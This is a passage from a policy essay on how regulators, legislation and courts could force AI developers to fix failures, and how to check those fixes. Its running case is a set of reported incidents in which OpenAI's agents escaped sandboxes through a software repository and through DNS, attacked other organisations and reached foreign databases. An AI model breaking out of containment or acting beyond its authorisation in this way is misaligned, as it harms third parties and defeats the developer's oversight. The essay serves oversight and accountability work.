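The FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, is the main attempt to create such a system across the United States. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Larger developers would face heavier requirements, including independent audits, risk frameworks and incident reports. The sponsors drew the bill from a broader one, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

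The proposal for mandatory independent security audits does not appear to have progressed far. In mid-November, Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* still said that US legislators were debating it.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of independent verification, says the government would license competing verification organisations and hold them and the developers to one standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". It could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate in practice. Verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to act.

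The serious threat of losing its licence gives a verifier some reason to be strict. But revocation may come too late to help with checking a fix, because the evidence against the verifier could be a second accident. The audits would also be annual, so if failures occur at random times, the average wait for the next audit is six months. Unless an incident triggers an extra check, a developer could announce a fix, restart, and release another model or two before a licensed verifier examined the fix or the new models.

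Fathom strongly supports the bill but wants it to give the government a fuller range of tools to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This criticism is right because, although an emergency power to stop a dangerous system is valuable, officials will hesitate to use it for a fault that has so far done little damage. The DNS gap at OpenAI would probably not have qualified as an imminent catastrophe. A power to order the company to close the gap within days, and then send a verifier promptly to check the fix, would have suited it much better.

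### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to less than the bill would. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it four days after OpenAI announced its second pause. According to the Associated Press, the commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. They are voluntary, and no court can enforce them.

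An external auditor could do a lot of good if a company gave it the right job, but none of the accord's commitments requires a company to have a particular fix checked, keep a system off until it passes, or tell the public the result. A company could keep all its promises and still do what OpenAI did in September.

| Arrangement | Who can order a remedy | Must anyone independent check it? | Who grants closure |
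|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | No | OpenAI |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | No, but the Commission can appoint experts | The Commission if it opens a case, otherwise the developer |
| Digital Services Act, Article 75 | The Commission | Yes, an auditor named in the action plan | The Commission |
| SB 53 | Nobody specifically | No | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The government, but Fathom thinks its tools come too late | Annual audits by licensed verifiers | Not clear |
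| White House accord | Nobody | No | The developer |

### California's lawsuit

A court may be able to order a fix where no regulator can. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the claims yet.

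Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* also reports an allegation that agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The state argues that all this broke its unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the public's rights. Bonta's office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

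OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. Anthropic's disclosure of break-ins by its own models supports his point about other companies, but doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

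California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). At a press conference, Bonta said the order should also ensure that OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. Press accounts of the complaint do not mention a request for an independent monitor.

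That may be the most important omission. Under an order to develop models safely, neither OpenAI nor the judge would know what counts as compliance. A judge could enforce an order that agents have no route to the internet and that a named expert attack the sandboxes every quarter and report to the court. California's unfair competition law lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unlawful practice, so a judgment or settlement could still include a monitor.

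The civil penalties, which the law caps at $2,500 per violation, may matter less than the orders. If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The state could argue for counting each misled customer instead, and a million misled customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion.

Getting evidence has been difficult even for the state. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A state attorney general can wait two months for answers about past incidents, so a verifier should not depend on lawsuits to find out whether a current fix works.

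### Rules for closing a case

Any closure rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the criterion is an escape rate below 1 in 1,000, and a verifier attacks a sandbox 300 times without getting out, the rate is probably below 1% but may still be too high. Work then resumes if the regulator has to prove that the sandbox is unsafe, but stays paused until about 2,700 more attacks have failed if the developer has to prove that it is safe. Putting the burden on the regulator is reasonable for a minor fault. The developer should carry it when the fault has already led to an attack on another company, because the developer controls the evidence and can speed up the testing.

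Both the developer and the verifier need deadlines. A developer might have three days to contain a serious failure, a month to present its root cause and planned fix, and a date for each corrective action after that. The delays at Silicon Valley Bank suggest that missing any of these deadlines should automatically trigger a restriction. Without a deadline for the verifier, a developer with a good fix could wait for months. If the verifier misses its deadline, it would be fairer to let the developer resume temporarily under extra monitoring, paid for by the regulator, than to close the case by default.

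The deadline should also run until the fix reaches the systems at risk, not just until someone has written it. During its September red-teaming, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so users went without the fix for more than six months.

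**Interim restrictions** work best when they cover every system that poses the same danger. OpenAI's September pause did this fairly well, because it applied to tool use by all its most capable models, not only the one that had escaped. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission impose temporary measures in urgent cases before it finishes investigating, and an AI regulator would need a similar power. The regulator should review the restrictions every week or two, since a company will be more willing to report a fault if it is likely to face a narrow pause rather than an open-ended shutdown.

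**Publication** should happen on the day work resumes. The notice could be a page long, giving the closure criteria, the results, who judged them and what remains open. There are good reasons to withhold technical details, as OpenAI had to do until a repaired version of Brotli was available, but they don't justify keeping the restart itself quiet for 22 days. Outsiders who know that a system is running again can watch for signs of the old failure. The more than 100 organisations that had already heard from OpenAI about unauthorised activity by its agents had a particular interest in knowing.

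**Reopening** a case depends on how it defined the failure. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a software repository, and in September one did so through DNS. The September incident was a new problem if the August case defined the failure as access through the repository, but a recurrence if it defined the failure as agents reaching the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The second definition is better because, as the Waymo recall suggested, people outside the company suffer the outcome whatever the mechanism. A recurrence within a year should therefore reopen the case, restore the restrictions and, if the developer checked the first fix itself, bring in an outside verifier.

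Closure could also be provisional at first. OpenAI's next known escape came 23 days after its restart. If escapes occurred at random about once every 23 days, there would be a 27% chance of going 30 days without one even if nothing had improved (e^(−30/23) ≈ 0.27). It would take 69 days without an escape to bring this chance down to 5%. These figures only illustrate the method, because one gap is a very poor basis for estimating a rate. Still, a month without escapes after a restart is probably weak evidence of a fix, and final closure should probably wait for closer to a quarter of normal work.

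Automatic reopening could discourage developers from looking for recurrences, because they would be punished for finding one. The regulator can reduce that risk by lowering the fine for developers who report a recurrence, without easing the restrictions, as it would for any self-reported fault.

**Appeals** have to be quick, because a court case could outlast several generations of models. A developer that thinks a verifier has wrongly failed its fix could ask a second verifier to repeat the disputed test within two weeks. The restrictions would stay in place until then. Others should also be able to object, because a developer has no reason to appeal when its case is closed too early. At American nuclear plants, anyone can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change, suspend or revoke a licence. A company that AI agents have attacked should have at least that right before the developer's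 case closes.

**Penalties for false claims** are the last safeguard, and Volkswagen's diesel cars show why an AI regulator would need them. In 2014 researchers found that the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and announced a recall that December to fix them. California's air regulator tested the recalled cars and found that the fix had only a limited benefit. It kept testing, and it and the federal environmental agency refused to approve the next year's diesel models until Volkswagen explained why emissions were higher on the road. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to detect tests and reduce emissions only during them. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, paid a $2.8 billion penalty and accepted an independent monitor for three years.

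The regulators could test the fix themselves and withhold something Volkswagen badly wanted. Without both powers, the matter might have ended with the recall. The later penalty was also large enough for other carmakers to notice. SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, but caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the AI Act's maximum of 3% would be $600 million.

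A high penalty should apply only to claims that the developer knew were false or had no reasonable basis for making. SB 53 already protects reasonable statements that a company makes in good faith, and a claim about a fix that fails despite honest testing belongs in that category. A senior executive could sign each request for closure, listing the corrective actions, the tests and any failed results, so that it is easier to tell whether a claim was made in good faith. American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. An executive who had to certify that OpenAI had patched every vulnerability on METR's list, for example, would probably have the patches checked before signing.
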